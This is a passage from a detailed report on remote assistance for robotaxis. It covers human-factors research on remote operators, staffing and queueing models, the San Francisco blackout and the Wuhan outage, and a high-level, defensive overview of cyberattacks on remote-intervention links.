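Markey's office supported its warning about overseas centres by citing a notice that the US Commerce Department published in March 2024 while preparing a rule on connected vehicles. The final rule, which took effect a year later, is narrower than the citation suggests. It bans imports and sales of passenger vehicles whose communications or automated driving software comes from companies with close enough ties to China or Russia. The software ban starts with model year 2027, and a ban on communications hardware follows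 with model year 2030. Vehicles over 10,000 lb (about 4.5 tonnes), including heavy lorries such as Aurora's, are exempt.

How the rule applies to remote operations depends on where the software runs. If a Chinese supplier wrote the program that connects a robotaxi to its operations centre, and the program runs on the car, the rule could prevent the car's sale. It does not regulate the remote operator's location, nationality or licence, and the Philippines is not one of its target countries. Even a centre in China might fall outside the rule if its staff used American software and the car itself contained nothing prohibited. The Commerce Department has wider powers to review technology deals involving foreign adversaries, and could probably use them against such a centre, but only case by case.

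## How well do people perform as remote operators?

A remote operator who answers a request must rely only on cameras and other sensors to understand a street they may never have seen. They cannot feel the car move, and they may hear little or nothing of the traffic around it. Researchers have tested people on parts of this job in simulators, but none of the seven companies told Senator Markey how often its staff give wrong answers.

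### Situation awareness at a distance

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (Schrank, Walocha and colleagues, 2024) applies Mica Endsley's 1995 model, which has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. Each level depends on the one before.

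When a delivery van blocks a lane, the operator must first see the van, the solid centre line and a nearby cyclist. They must then work out that the van's driver is unloading and will not move soon. Finally, they must anticipate that the cyclist will reach the gap at the same time as the car.

Distance weakens all three levels. The operator sees only what the cameras capture and the network transmits. Schrank and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment in which people who watched a remote scene on video were poor at identifying objects and staying oriented. Understanding is harder because the operator usually connects after the car has stopped, and so has not seen the van pull up or its driver get out. The operator must also anticipate the cyclist's movements from a slightly old image, and there is a further delay before the car acts on the answer.

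Operators also need to understand what the software is doing. Colley and colleagues describe an earlier project, HAVOC, in which 15 participants monitored ten automated lorries and helped with five events. The participants wanted to see all the way round the vehicle and were unsure when the automation could take over again.

### How quickly can people resolve a request?

Schrank and colleagues, most of them at the German Aerospace Center, tested 34 people aged 23 to 31 at a prototype workplace with seven screens. All had a driving licence and the kind of technical qualification that German law requires of a technical supervisor.

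Each participant handled three simulated requests. In the first, a puddle reflected the surrounding buildings and the car could not determine whether the road was clear, so the operator had to check the road and give clearance. In the second, the operator set waypoints to take the car round a parked vehicle through the oncoming lane. In the third, the operator chose a new route around a closed road.

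Participants first handled the requests with nothing else to do, then again while doing a memory task. They heard a digit every five seconds and said whether it matched the previous one or, in a harder version, the one before that. The task represented the other work or distractions an operator might face.

Participants took six to eight seconds on average to accept a request, and the memory task made no significant difference. The table gives the average number of seconds they then needed to finish.

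| Request | No memory task | Easier memory task | Harder memory task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the car to pass a puddle | 33 | 29 | 34 |
| Set a path round a parked vehicle | 51 | 47 | 54 |
| Choose a route round a closed road | 46 | 45 | 54 |

The harder memory task added about seven seconds compared with the easier one. Yet people were also slower with no memory task than with the easier one, possibly because everyone handled the requests without a memory task first, when they had less practice. If so, a second task slows people down more than the table suggests.

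These times are far longer than the few seconds that companies report. The participants were beginners who had explored the workplace for five to ten minutes and then had a guided run through each request. A trained agent answering a yes-or-no question should be much quicker. But the participants knew that a request was coming, while a real operator may have waited some time for one. Even the puddle, which needed only a clearance, took about 40 seconds from the moment the request appeared.

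Drivers inside a car react faster than remote operators. A 2019 analysis of 129 studies found that drivers took 2.7 seconds on average to take control after the car alerted them, although individual results ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned* (Rudin, Lettie and colleagues, 2025) uses this analysis as a rough baseline for remote staff. The analysis measures only the time until drivers take control, which they can do before understanding why the car alerted them.

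### Feeling aware and being right

The German experiment measured how fast people worked but not how often they chose the wrong action. To measure situation awareness, Schrank and colleagues asked participants to rate their own, using a standard questionnaire that combines three ratings:

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

Demand is the attention the situation requires, and supply is the attention the person can give it. On a scale from −5 to 13, the average score fell from 7.6 without the memory task to 6.0 with the harder version of it.

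Part of that fall may come from the formula, because a second task can raise the demand that people report, which lowers the score even if they understand the street as well as before. Self-ratings also cannot reveal a confident mistake. An agent who wrongly believed that a school bus had no active signals might rate their own awareness highly. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which this questionnaire mostly reflected people's confidence, while pausing the simulation and asking people what was around them better captured what they knew.

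### Screens and a vibrating vest

In a review for the American research organisation MITRE, Rudin and colleagues recommend putting the essential information in a single window with a clear statement of the problem. One reason they give is that in the crashes of two Boeing 737 Max airliners in 2018 and 2019, alerts spread around the cockpit added to the crews' workload and made it harder to understand what had gone wrong.

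That advice seems to conflict with a seven-screen workplace, and people who tried an earlier version with six monitors and a touchscreen complained of too much information. But participants in the later German experiment gave theirs a respectable 76 out of 100 for usability. In Colley and colleagues' experiment, scores on a single monitor ranged from 58 to 82 depending on how the volunteers guided the cars. The operators' tasks probably matter at least as much as the number of screens.

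In 2025, Wang and colleagues tested a vest that vibrates to show where hazards are. Eighteen postgraduate students and research staff at Cranfield University monitored a simulated car and a simulated drone using screens, the vest, or both. After about ten seconds of uneventful travel, up to three other vehicles approached from roughly 50 m away at 15 m/s, which left a little over three seconds before they arrived.

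Participants rated their awareness higher with the vest than with the screens alone, and their workload did not increase. Both results held even when the researchers switched the screens off. But the participants' task was to report hazards, and the vest gave them the positions directly. They did not have to recognise a police officer's signal or judge whether a driver was about to move off, so it would be rash to conclude that a remote operator could manage without seeing the street.

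In real use, such a vest could also signal only the hazards that the car's software had detected, and an operator who came to rely on it might look less carefully for others. The vest seems most useful for drawing attention to a known hazard outside the operator's view, with the cameras still available for everything else.

### What delay does to a person

The 300 ms that people often quote as the delay at which remote operation becomes a problem is a figure for remote driving. A remote driver turns the wheel, watches what the car does and adjusts. If the picture arrives late, the driver may see no response at first, turn the wheel further and then have to turn it back.

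In *A Survey on Remote Operation of Road Vehicles*, Amador, Aramrattana and Vinel (2022) expect responses to be less time-critical in remote assistance than in remote driving, because a remote assistant does not steer. Markey's office found no established limit on delay for remote assistance. Zoox's worst-case delay of 333 ms would be a concern if its staff steered the cars, but it does not show that their advice is unsafe.

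Delay also affects how sharp an operator's image should be. Colley and colleagues cite research in which larger, sharper images took longer to arrive over wireless networks. A remote assistant who has to read a temporary road sign is better off with a sharper image, but a remote driver needs a more recent one.

Colley and colleagues also cite Cummings and others, who warn that expecting a remote operator to take over a fast-moving car within seconds would be unsafe. On this view, remote operators should take over only cars that have already pulled over or are travelling at less than about 10 mph. Tesla's cap on direct control fits this advice, although its operators have hit stationary objects below that speed.

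### Watching all day or waiting for a call

Someone who watches reliable vehicles sees nothing go wrong for almost the whole shift. Their attention drifts, and then they suddenly need all of it when a rare hazard appears. Psychologists call the ability to stay alert for rare events vigilance.

Suppose, as an invented example, that once in every 5,000 hours of driving a car makes a mistake that an observer could catch. An operator who watches five cars for 35 hours a week, 46 weeks a year, covers 8,050 hours of driving and would see one or two such mistakes a year. The operator would get almost no practice at catching mistakes, which is the purpose of the job, and even less if the cars became safer.

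Operators can also trust the software too much. They may be wide awake and looking at the right screen, yet accept a bad plan because the previous ones were good. This matters most at May Mobility and Motional, where staff may approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes. If 99 plans in 100 are sound, someone who approves every plan without looking is right 99% of the time, and an ordinary accuracy score would barely distinguish them from a careful colleague. A company could test for over-trust by including known bad plans in simulator sessions and counting how many each operator rejects.

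Operators who work on call avoid many hours of uneventful watching, but they also lack the context that watching builds up. An agent who joins when the car requests help with a traffic cone does not know that the car has already hesitated twice, or that a police officer waved it back a minute ago. The request can also narrow the agent's attention, so that they study the cone and miss an ambulance behind the car. Waymo's agents can rewind the video, which should help if they take the time.

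The two arrangements therefore tend to lead to different errors. A person who watches continuously is more likely to miss an event or notice it late, while a person on call is more likely to give a wrong answer after seeing too little of the scene, and cannot catch the car's mistakes unless it calls. Someone who only approves plans is mainly at risk of approving them out of habit. A remote driver can make any of these mistakes and can also steer or accelerate badly.

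MITRE's review suggests some compromises. Staff could check each vehicle from time to time, much as pilots regularly check an autopilot. An operations centre could also keep a map of places where cars often need help, and prompt someone to watch a car as it approaches one.

An early warning gives the operator time to understand the situation. In an experiment from 2000 that the review describes, pilots received warnings of possible collisions either six or ten minutes ahead. They could adjust their course in less than a minute, but they preferred the ten-minute warning because it let them watch how events developed. But earlier warnings also include more false alarms.

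A car's own sensors give far less notice than that. Colley and colleagues assumed that a car could sense 200 m ahead, a distance it covers in about 13 seconds at 35 mph. The beginners in the German experiment took three times as long to deal with a puddle. A map of known trouble spots, or a report from another car in the fleet, could warn an operator much sooner, but neither would help with a problem that nobody has met before.

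Rudin and colleagues list, as one of the field's near-term priorities, experiments on when remote staff become overloaded under different ways of organising the work. Until researchers run these experiments, the choice between having operators watch vehicles and having them wait until they are needed is based more on reasoning and experience from other fields than on tests with remote operators.

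### Lessons from other control rooms

For their review, Rudin and colleagues visited two operations centres for automated vehicles and drew comparisons with aviation, hospitals, cybersecurity and space flight. Most of their advice is based on practices that seem to work in other fields, rather than on trials with remote operators. Although companies in the industry supported the review and contributed to it, Rudin and colleagues recommend treating remote assistance as safety-critical until there is enough evidence that it introduces no safety risks. The companies' preferred definition assumes from the start that it is not safety-critical.

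Airline dispatchers are one model for remote operators. In the United States, they must pass an official examination with spoken and practical parts, and failing any task means failing the whole examination. Dispatchers also work on particular areas and routes, which they come to know well. A remote operator who knows a city could recognise a junction where police often direct traffic after a match. Waymo trains its overseas agents on local road rules, but did not state in its letter whether agents serve particular cities. Using a single pool of agents for every city makes busy periods easier to cover, but somewhat reduces this local knowledge.

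Pilots also get help remembering procedures. When an aircraft system reports a fault, the display can bring up the right checklist. A remote operator's screen could likewise show a checklist after a crash, starting with a check that nobody is under the car before it moves.

The handover between shifts is another weak point. Space shuttle mission controllers allowed an hour for it. The outgoing controller briefed the replacement at the workstation, and the incoming staff then briefed one another over voice channels that colleagues could hear, which gave them a chance to catch misunderstandings. The example shifts in Waymo's letter (5 am to 2 pm, 1 pm to 10 pm and 9 pm to 6 am) overlap by an hour, although the company does not say that agents use the time for a handover. Even agents who do not follow particular cars need to know about road closures and software faults that the previous shift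 discovered.

### Training, shifts and breaks

The table summarises what the companies' letters disclose about how they prepare operators and keep them alert.

| Company | Training and checks | Hours and breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Coursework, shadowing, supervised practice and skill assessments | 12-hour day or night shifts; lunch and other breaks away from the workstation |
| May Mobility | Multi-day course, simulations, then supervised work with live vehicles | 8¼ hours including breaks; 10 minutes off per 75 worked, plus a 30-minute lunch |
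| Motional | About 60 days of classroom, closed-course and supervised work | Not given |
| Nuro | Structured qualification programme; no details | Fatigue programme; hours not given |
| Tesla | Classroom and in-car training, simulated cases, approval by a team lead | Typically 7.5 hours of active work, two 15-minute breaks and a 30-minute lunch; at most five days in a row |
| Waymo | Test for each type of request; recertification every six months | Typically nine-hour shifts, some overnight; agents can log out for a break |
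| Zoox | Extra training when tools or operating areas change; regular audits | Regular breaks; hours not given |

The best-supported of these practices is keeping distractions away from the operator. In the German experiment, extra mental work slowed people down and made them feel less aware. In the analysis of drivers, using a handheld device added 1.3 seconds to the average time to take control. Schrank and colleagues also cite a 2016 train collision at Bad Aibling, in Bavaria, that killed 12 people after a traffic controller had been playing a game on a phone. Waymo bans personal devices from its operations floor, and May Mobility keeps them out of reach during shifts. Aurora limits both their use and irrelevant conversation.

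The same evidence supports dividing up the work, and Schrank and colleagues suggest that one person guide the vehicle while another talks to its passengers. Having too little to do is also bad for attention, and Rudin and colleagues think well-designed side tasks can help. These suggestions are compatible if operators stop their side tasks when a vehicle needs help.

Regular breaks make sense for the same reason, but none of the letters cites research for its schedule. May Mobility's timetable guarantees that everyone rests, whereas Waymo relies more on agents noticing that they are tired. Waymo's agents can take a break easily, because the system stops sending them requests as soon as they log out. However, tired people may misjudge how tired they are, and Waymo also measures how quickly agents handle requests. A fixed minimum number of breaks, with extra ones on demand, would guarantee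 rest and still let agents stop when they feel tired. Tesla's policy comes close to this.

Aurora's 12-hour shifts are the hardest to defend on the evidence available. Interiano wrote that specialists alternate between three and four working days a week, which averages 42 hours including breaks. Long shifts mean fewer handovers, specialists get three or four days off at a time, and Aurora trains them to manage fatigue. But its letter contains no evidence that specialists judge a road closure just as well late in a 12-hour shift or in the middle of the night.

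Centres in different time zones could reduce night work. Rudin and colleagues describe a "follow the sun" arrangement in which each site works during its own day. Waymo's agents in the Philippines could cover much of the American night this way. But Waymo handles its most complex events only from the United States, so a round-the-clock service still needs some American staff at night.

Whether operators admit to being tired depends partly on the consequences, because an operator who fears losing the job has a reason to stay quiet. Aurora promises not to retaliate against staff who report fatigue, and May Mobility takes tired agents off live work without disciplinary action. Tesla does not require operators who report fatigue to continue, but it also warns in its letter that drowsiness may lead to dismissal.

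Waymo recertifies its agents every six months, which ensures that they refresh their skills, but there is no particular evidence for that interval. An agent's knowledge can become outdated the day after a test if the company changes the car's software. Rudin and colleagues recommend briefing staff on such changes and training them where necessary. Zoox already gives extra training when its tools change or its cars start serving a new area. A sensible programme would combine regular recertification with training prompted by changes.

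Simulators are a good way to practise rare events, and both Waymo and May Mobility build exercises from real incidents. Trainees can make mistakes without endangering anyone, and the instructor knows what the right answer was. The companies could also use the live sessions they already record to compare error rates by hour of shift, time since the last break and time since the last test. This would show whether 12-hour shifts are too long or testing every six months is too infrequent.

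## How many vehicles can one operator support?

Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty for a fleet of some 3,000 cars in February 2026, or roughly 43 cars per agent. A remote driver can handle only one vehicle at a time. Agents who take requests from a shared pool can support many more, because each car needs help only occasionally. The limit depends on how often the cars request help, how long each request takes to answer and how long a car can reasonably wait.

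Waymo's fleet has grown since February, reaching roughly 4,000 cars in October, according to a Semafor report cited in Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026). The targets are 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. The expansion will be paid for with $5 billion in new funding, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026). Waymo does not appear to have published a newer count of its agents. If 70 are still on duty, there are now about 57 cars per agent. At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 agents.

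### Why 43 cars per agent is not a workload

Many of the 3,000 cars are charging, parked or being cleaned at any moment. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. Assuming each car averages 15 mph including stops, about 1,600 cars are driving at a typical moment, or 23 for each agent.

The agents also do different jobs. Some belong to the Event Response Team, and others may be checking whether a cabin is clean. Waymo's weekly figures still give an upper limit on the average help per trip. Seventy agents working round the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo's cars make about 400,000 trips a week. Even if the agents never paused, they could spend an average of at most 106 seconds on each trip.

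Nobody outside the companies can say how much of that time the cars use, because all seven companies withheld figures on how often their vehicles need help. Waymo wrote in its letter that it tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing, but that publishing the figures would show competitors how its engineering is progressing. Interiano wrote only that the frequency at Aurora "varies". May Mobility argued that the numbers could mislead because companies count these sessions differently. That is a fair objection to comparing today's figures, but a regulator could solve this by requiring every company to use the same definition of a request.

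Waymo also expects its cars to need less help per mile as the software improves, so its staff need not grow as fast as its fleet. To run 20,000 cars with 70 agents at the present workload per agent, it would have to cut help requests per car by 85%.

### A worked example

A simple model shows how quickly a comfortable workload can become impossible. It uses Waymo's February figures of 3,000 cars and 70 agents. It assumes that all the cars are driving, that each drives for an average of 30 minutes before it requests help, that an agent takes 30 seconds to answer, and that the car waits until the answer arrives.

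Each car then repeats a 30.5-minute cycle: 30 minutes of driving and half a minute of getting help. About 98 cars ask for help every minute (3,000 divided by 30.5). Each takes up half a minute of an agent's time, so about 49 agents are busy and 21 are free.

The free agents handle random increases in requests. If cars request help independently of one another, the number of busy agents varies around 49 with a standard deviation of about 7. Seventy agents is three standard deviations above the average, so a car would hardly ever have to wait. Cars would wait more often at a small company with the same ratio of cars to agents. With 300 cars and 7 agents, about 5 agents would be busy on average, with a standard deviation of about 2, so all 7 would fairly often be busy when a car requested help.

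Now let each car ask every 10 minutes. Answering without a queue would take 143 agents (3,000 × 0.5 / 10.5), but the 70 on duty can give at most 140 answers a minute. The response-time law, a standard result from the study of computer systems, gives the delay:

R = N / X − Z

Here N is the number of cars, X is the number of answers per minute, Z is the driving time between requests, and R is the time from request to answer. The law holds because each car sends a request once every Z + R minutes, so N cars generate N / (Z + R) requests a minute, which over time must equal X. With 3,000 cars and 140 answers a minute, a cycle lasts 21.4 minutes. Each car drives for 10 of those minutes and spends the other 11.4 waiting for an answer that takes an agent 30 seconds to give.

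| Driving time between requests | Agents needed to avoid a queue | Time from request to answer | Cars waiting or getting help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 49 | 30 seconds | 49 |
| 20 minutes | 73 | 1.4 minutes | 200 |
| 15 minutes | 97 | 6.4 minutes | 900 |
| 10 minutes | 143 | 11.4 minutes | 1,600 |

The queue begins to build when each car requests help more often than about once every 21 minutes. Tripling the request rate makes answers take 23 times as long and leaves more than half the fleet waiting. If agents need 45 seconds instead of 30 to answer because the scenes are more confusing, the 11-minute delay grows to 22 minutes.

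Agents have less work when the ADS resolves requests by itself. Waymo says its cars resolve the "vast majority" before an agent answers. Suppose each car asks for help every 10 minutes but withdraws four in five requests before an agent opens them. Each car then needs an agent's help only about once every 50 minutes, which keeps about 30 agents busy. But if an agent spends 10 seconds looking at each of the withdrawn requests before the car withdraws it, about 68 of the 70 agents are busy again.

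Waymo's cars also keep driving while they wait for an answer, if they can, so a slow answer often causes no delay, but it matters a great deal when a car will not enter a junction without one.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's account of the day, explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a person to confirm before they cross. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also sent a "concentrated spike" of confirmation requests, which created a backlog, and some cars waited in already congested streets.

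Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when its service was young, and they had worked in smaller outages. Requesting a check at a dark junction is sensible for a single car, but hundreds of cars doing so at once can block traffic across a city.

The fullest record of the effects is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency (SFMTA) filed with state regulators for itself and the emergency services. According to Waymo's figures in the filing, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, an average of about two per car. In 96% of these stops the car eventually drove on, and in the rest staff or responders had to retrieve it. The county transportation authority (SFCTA) was counting stops, not cars, when it later wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled.

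Waymo cars got in the way of the fire department three times. In the early afternoon, firefighters heading to the burning substation had to move one to let more crews through. At 5:14 pm the city dispatched an ambulance, and a disabled Waymo on its route delayed it by 40 minutes. At about 5:40 pm another car blocked a fire engine heading to a working fire near Grant Avenue, although at 5:32 pm the city had messaged robotaxi companies to avoid the area. A dispatcher who called Waymo about it was still on hold at 5:53 pm.

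Responders blocked by a stopped car can normally call the company, but this time it was slow to answer. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. They were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than usual. Waymo later told the city's supervisors that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed its answers to the hotline, so first responders, who most needed priority, were held up by the same backlog as the cars.

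Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm, after the mayor contacted the company. Most of the 42 incidents the city recorded that day came between 6 pm and 8 pm, because cancelling new rides did not free the cars already stuck. In seven of the 42, Waymos blocked public transport, delaying one tram or bus by 41 minutes. The city warned that its staff had recorded only some of the cases because they were busy with the emergency.

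### Was it only a shortage of people?

The published numbers don't fit a simple shortage of agents very well. Suppose the cars made all 7,000 crossings between 2:18 pm, when the city sent firefighters to the substation, and 5:55 pm, and asked for confirmation every time. At 30 seconds per answer, those requests would have occupied about 16 agents, fewer than a quarter of the 70 whom Waymo had on duty two months later. At two minutes per answer, they would have occupied about 65. The checks may therefore have taken much longer than a normal answer, or the cars may have asked repeatedly or in bursts. It is also possible that only some of the agents held the right certification, or that something else slowed the replies.

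The mobile network is one possible cause of the delays. In a San Francisco Standard article reposted by LightSource, a Waymo spokesperson blamed them on the scale of the outage "and its impact on local connectivity". Waymo did not mention connectivity in its fuller account a day later.

Poor management of the request queue is another possible cause of delays. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who specialises in automated driving, suggests this in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, though he makes clear that he is speculating. He has seen robotaxi companies with inadequate systems for ranking, assigning and reassigning requests, and he argues that a bad system can make delays much longer than a lack of staff would. He also noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering a request from the car at the back of such a line doesn't help until someone frees the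 car at the front.

Koopman similarly told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The two are hard to separate here, because the software controlled when the cars requested help, while the company chose how many people were available to respond.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised better emergency procedures and updated training for first responders. At a hearing in March 2026, it apologised and described a new system for ranking problems and more training for hotline staff. Sam Cooper of Waymo told the hearing that the company now keeps a line of communication open during large events, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

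Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported in January that Waymo would not say how many cars had stalled or when. Waymo released the three totals in the city's filing soon afterwards, but at the hearing it still would not say how long cars had blocked traffic, how many remote operators it had for its fleet, or when it would have more capacity. Without those figures, the city cannot tell whether the hotline would be adequate in another emergency.

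None of the later events was a blackout on the same scale, so none was a clean test of the changes. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) reported that Waymo cars contributed to gridlock during the 2026 Fourth of July celebrations, and that Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked the state for standards on how robotaxis behave in major events and emergencies.

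In November, Waymo acted earlier. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), it tracked an approaching storm and reduced its fleet before pausing service on the 18th. One car still blocked a flooded junction and another broke down. Five days later, Waymo withdrew its whole San Francisco service before the next storms arrived (Barmann (2026), in *Monday Morning Headlines*, gives the start as 4 am). This keeps the streets clear, but it leaves people who rely on robotaxis without them in bad weather.

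### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. The police received the first reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said in a video cited by Reuters that at least 100 cars were affected. Police reported no injuries, although videos showed other vehicles rear-ending some of the stationary cars.

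*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes an account from Lu Guanggu, a passenger whose car halted on an elevated ring road. He called customer service repeatedly, but nobody answered. After about half an hour, a recorded message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. He could have opened the doors but stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. His 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (FintecDaily, 2026) reports that when another passenger pressed the emergency button, someone answered within seconds, mentioned a network fault and let the passenger out.

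Police initially attributed the stops to a "system failure", and no more specific cause has been established. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that so many simultaneous stops pointed to a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's central systems, more than to a fault in the driving software. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, presents that explanation as fact and adds that the lost connection triggered a programmed stop. The explanation fits what the passengers heard, but neither Baidu nor the government has confirmed it. A city official promised in April to publish the findings. FintecDaily reported in September that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or its fixes. None of these accounts contains evidence of an attack or a remote operator's mistake.

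In April, before any public explanation, three Chinese government agencies called in officials from cities with robotaxis and told them to review their own safety monitoring. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the government had suspended new licences for Level 4 vehicles (The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, 2026). The freeze stopped every company, not only Baidu, from adding robotaxis, starting new trials or entering new cities. Existing services elsewhere could continue, but Baidu's service in Wuhan remained closed.

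The national review ended in late June, and permits then resumed gradually in some cities, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Apollo Go returned to a few outlying districts of Wuhan by August. A draft mandatory national standard, completed in June, would require an ADS to respond sensibly by itself when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. A car that stopped in a fast lane and waited to be reconnected would presumably not comply.

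### When every car needs help at once

In San Francisco, requests reached the remote staff faster than they could handle them. In Wuhan, the staff may have lost contact with the cars completely. The mechanisms were probably different, but in both cities a single event affected many vehicles at once, which engineers call a correlated failure.

A shared pool of agents is economical only because cars usually need help at different times. In the worked example, 21 spare agents are plenty for chance variation, but not for an event that triples every car's requests. The average workload on an ordinary day is therefore a poor guide to how a service will cope with an earthquake, which could knock out traffic signals, damage roads and cut the mobile network at the same time, just when emergency services most need the streets. After the blackout, Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco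 Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake.

The most dependable remedy is to build cars that need less help. A car that can safely cross a junction where the traffic lights are out, without asking for confirmation, adds nothing to the queue and can carry on if the network fails. Smith argues that a vehicle may not qualify as Level 4 if it pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for assistance where a human driver would not. Removing the check carries some risk, because the person confirming a crossing might occasionally have spotted a police officer directing traffic. A car could instead request confirmation only when an agent is free, and otherwise cross with extra caution or pull over before the junction. Engineers can prepare for blackouts this way now that one has happened, but they may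 have written no special rule for the next event.

Extra staff help when a company can predict problems. Waymo could put more agents on duty for a storm or a public holiday. For a sudden event, the extra agents would already have to be on duty and trained for that type of request. In the example, a company would need to pay 73 more agents to be available for an emergency that might come once a year, and they couldn't help if the cars had lost their connection. Zoox has a more practical safeguard. It monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available. That limits the number of cars that can get into trouble, provided the company acts before the streets jam.

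A single command to the whole fleet avoids the queue because agents don't have to answer hundreds of requests separately. During the blackout, Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and then brought them back to their depots in waves. An earlier command might have prevented the ambulance's 40-minute delay. Smith points out that to clear a jam, the system also has to work out which car to move first, which is difficult if it treats each request separately. Cars also need somewhere to pull over, and hundreds of them looking for kerb space in a gridlocked district could add to the congestion. Attackers could also do harm by misusing a command that halts the fleet or by sending enough false requests to overwhelm the agents.

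In its filing, San Francisco asks state regulators to require companies to write emergency plans, consult the city about them and test them in exercises, including on the road if the city requests it. The requirements would grow with the size of the fleet. This seems more useful than a fixed limit on vehicles per operator, which would be too strict when cars rarely need help and too lax when the whole fleet needs it at once. The city has good reason to want exercises. On 8 June 2025, six months before the blackout, its dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times in another emergency, spent 38 minutes on the line and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

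## How can remote intervention be attacked?

Carmakers have mostly protected vehicles from hackers by keeping outside signals away from safety-critical functions such as steering and braking. Remote intervention needs the opposite, because a person in an operations centre can help a vehicle only if it accepts messages from outside and acts on them. Stuttard, Forrest and colleagues (2022), in *Review of cyber security best practices for inclusion in CAV safety cases*, point out this conflict and found little published guidance on how to handle it. (A CAV is a connected and automated vehicle.)

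Some companies argue that hackers cannot drive their vehicles remotely because nobody can. Waymo told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that "You cannot actually hack into it, connect to it, and drive it remotely", according to SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns*. Interiano made the same argument about Aurora's lorries.

An attacker does not have to drive a car to do harm with it. In Austin, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after an agent wrongly answered "No" to a question about the bus's signals. An attacker able to send that answer could have produced the same result.

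### The parts an attacker could aim at

*Teleoperation Technologies for Enhancing Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Lu, Zhong and Shi) describes how information travels from the vehicle, over the mobile network, to the operator's screen and back. An attacker can target any point on this loop.

The vehicle end consists of the sensors, a modem and the software that sends requests and receives answers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Answering the Inherent Cyber-Challenges of Teleoperation* warns that someone who compromises this software could control the vehicle or cut it off from help. An attacker might also get in through the connection between this software and the driving software.

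The mobile network usually belongs to a telecoms company, so the robotaxi company cannot secure all of it. Cloud services, which run on shared servers, can pass requests and answers between many vehicles and operators. *Hardening the CAV Ecosystem to Reduce Cybersecurity Risks* (Zhang, Mao and Feng, 2026) describes how a hacker might insert false data through the 5G network or the cloud. An intruder in the cloud might also pose as an entire operations centre.

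An attacker could reach the operations centre's network and workstations over the internet or by walking into the building. The last target is the operator. An intruder can take over the operator's account or deceive the operator instead.

Most messages from a centre go to one vehicle, but some go to the whole fleet. Rudin and colleagues give the example of avoidance areas, which are map zones that all the vehicles must stay out of. Someone who could edit the map might keep every car out of a district, or delete the zone that keeps them away from a fire. An account that can edit the map therefore needs far more protection than one that can only respond to requests from individual cars.

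### Kinds of attack

Security engineers often sort threats into six categories under the acronym STRIDE, which Stuttard and colleagues apply to remotely operated vehicles. Spoofing means posing as someone else, and tampering means inserting, changing or deleting data. Repudiation means denying responsibility for an action. Information disclosure covers leaks, such as a stranger watching a car's camera feed. Denial of service makes a system unavailable to the people who need it, and elevation of privilege gives someone more authority than they should have.

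The table lists the main attacks on remote intervention. How far each one reaches depends partly on the company's design.

| Attack | Likely harm | One vehicle or many? |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonating an operator | False advice, or direct control where the vehicle allows it | Usually one at a time |
| Altering a command on the way | The vehicle receives a different answer or path from the one the operator sent | One; many if the attacker controls a shared server |
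| Replaying an old command | The vehicle acts on an answer that was right earlier | One; many if the attacker controls a shared server |
| Falsifying what the operator sees | An honest operator gives a wrong answer | One; many if the attacker controls a shared server |
| Blocking the link | The vehicle stops, or carries on without help | Vehicles near a jammer; the fleet if a central service fails |
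| Flooding the centre with requests | Vehicles that really need help have to wait | The fleet |
| Stealing credentials | Anything the account permits | One at a time with an agent's account; the fleet with some administrators' accounts |
| An insider | The same, by someone who knows how the company checks its staff | The same |
| A compromised supplier | Hidden access, or a harmful software update | Every vehicle or workstation that uses the product |

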